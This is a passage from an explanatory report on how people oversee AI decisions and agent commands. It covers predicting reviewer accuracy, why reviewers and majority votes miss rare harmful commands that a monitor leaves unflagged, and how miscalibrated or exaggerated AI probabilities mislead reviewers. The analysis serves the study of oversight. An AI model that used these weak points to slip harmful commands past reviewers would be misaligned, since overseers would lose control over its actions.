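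V(x) still predicted accuracy much better than the usual method, which assumes that people are as accurate with the AI's help as without it. For statements in the lowest and highest of the three groups, people's actual accuracy with help was 73% and 78%. V(x) predicted 73% and 79%, while the usual method predicted 61% and 74%.

A larger change in the mix of actions could cause larger errors. Suppose a company measures V(x) on the agent's file commands and then uses the agent to send e-mails. A 50% chance of harm might be easy to resolve for a deletion, because the developer can open the folder, but nearly impossible for an e-mail to a stranger. Accuracy at the same x would then be very different, and the company would have to measure V(x) again.

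### Rare and severe harms

About a third of the statements in the experiment were false, so participants had plenty of practice at finding false ones. Harmful commands are much rarer, and rarity by itself makes people miss more, as Wolfe and colleagues found with tools in cluttered pictures. In one study in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), individuals missed more than half of the targets when 10% of the items were targets. Combining several people's answers made the misses more frequent, although it usually reduces errors. If five people each miss 55% of targets independently, a majority vote misses 59%.

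Measuring V(x) for rare harms would also take a long time. Only 10 of the 9,415 commands that monitor A leaves unflagged are harmful, so the company would have to record about 94,000 reviews of unflagged commands to see how people respond to 100 harmful ones. Planting errors would be quicker, but it would make harm more common, which may change the behaviour the company wants to measure.

V(x) measures only accuracy, so a design meant to prevent severe harms needs a different measure of success. In the earlier server example, approving every command was more accurate than the developer's review but did more than twice as much harm, so a design that maximised accuracy would have let every command through. Agarwal and colleagues allow for goals other than accuracy, but a company most concerned about severe harms would have to measure misses and wrong refusals separately.

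It would also have to measure them in realistic work. Dhanorkar and colleagues note that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, and they see a disconnect between this research and practice. The fact-checkers had 35 cents at stake on each statement and always learned the right answer, whereas a developer may have a customer database at stake and never learn which approvals were mistakes.

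### When the AI's probabilities are wrong

The rule for dividing the work also fails if the AI's probabilities are not calibrated. Suppose the AI rates a group of statements at 81%, but only 57% of them are true. The rule lets the AI decide these statements on the assumption that it will be right 81% of the time, but it is right only 57% of the time. People shown the correct figure would have been right 64% of the time.

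A designer can correct the probabilities by comparing past probabilities with what turned out to be true, as the researchers did for GPT-4o. This works when the AI's errors change slowly and someone eventually learns the right answers. It is much harder for rare harms, or after an update suddenly changes the AI's behaviour.

A designer might also deliberately exaggerate the probabilities to compensate for people's under-response. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the effect of showing people 100% whenever the AI's probability was at least 75%, and 0% whenever it was 32% or less. If people went on responding to the displayed numbers as before, accuracy would rise from 73.5% to 74.7%. Once they learned what the exaggerated numbers meant, it would fall to 73.3%, because the display would no longer distinguish a probability of 75% from one of 99%.
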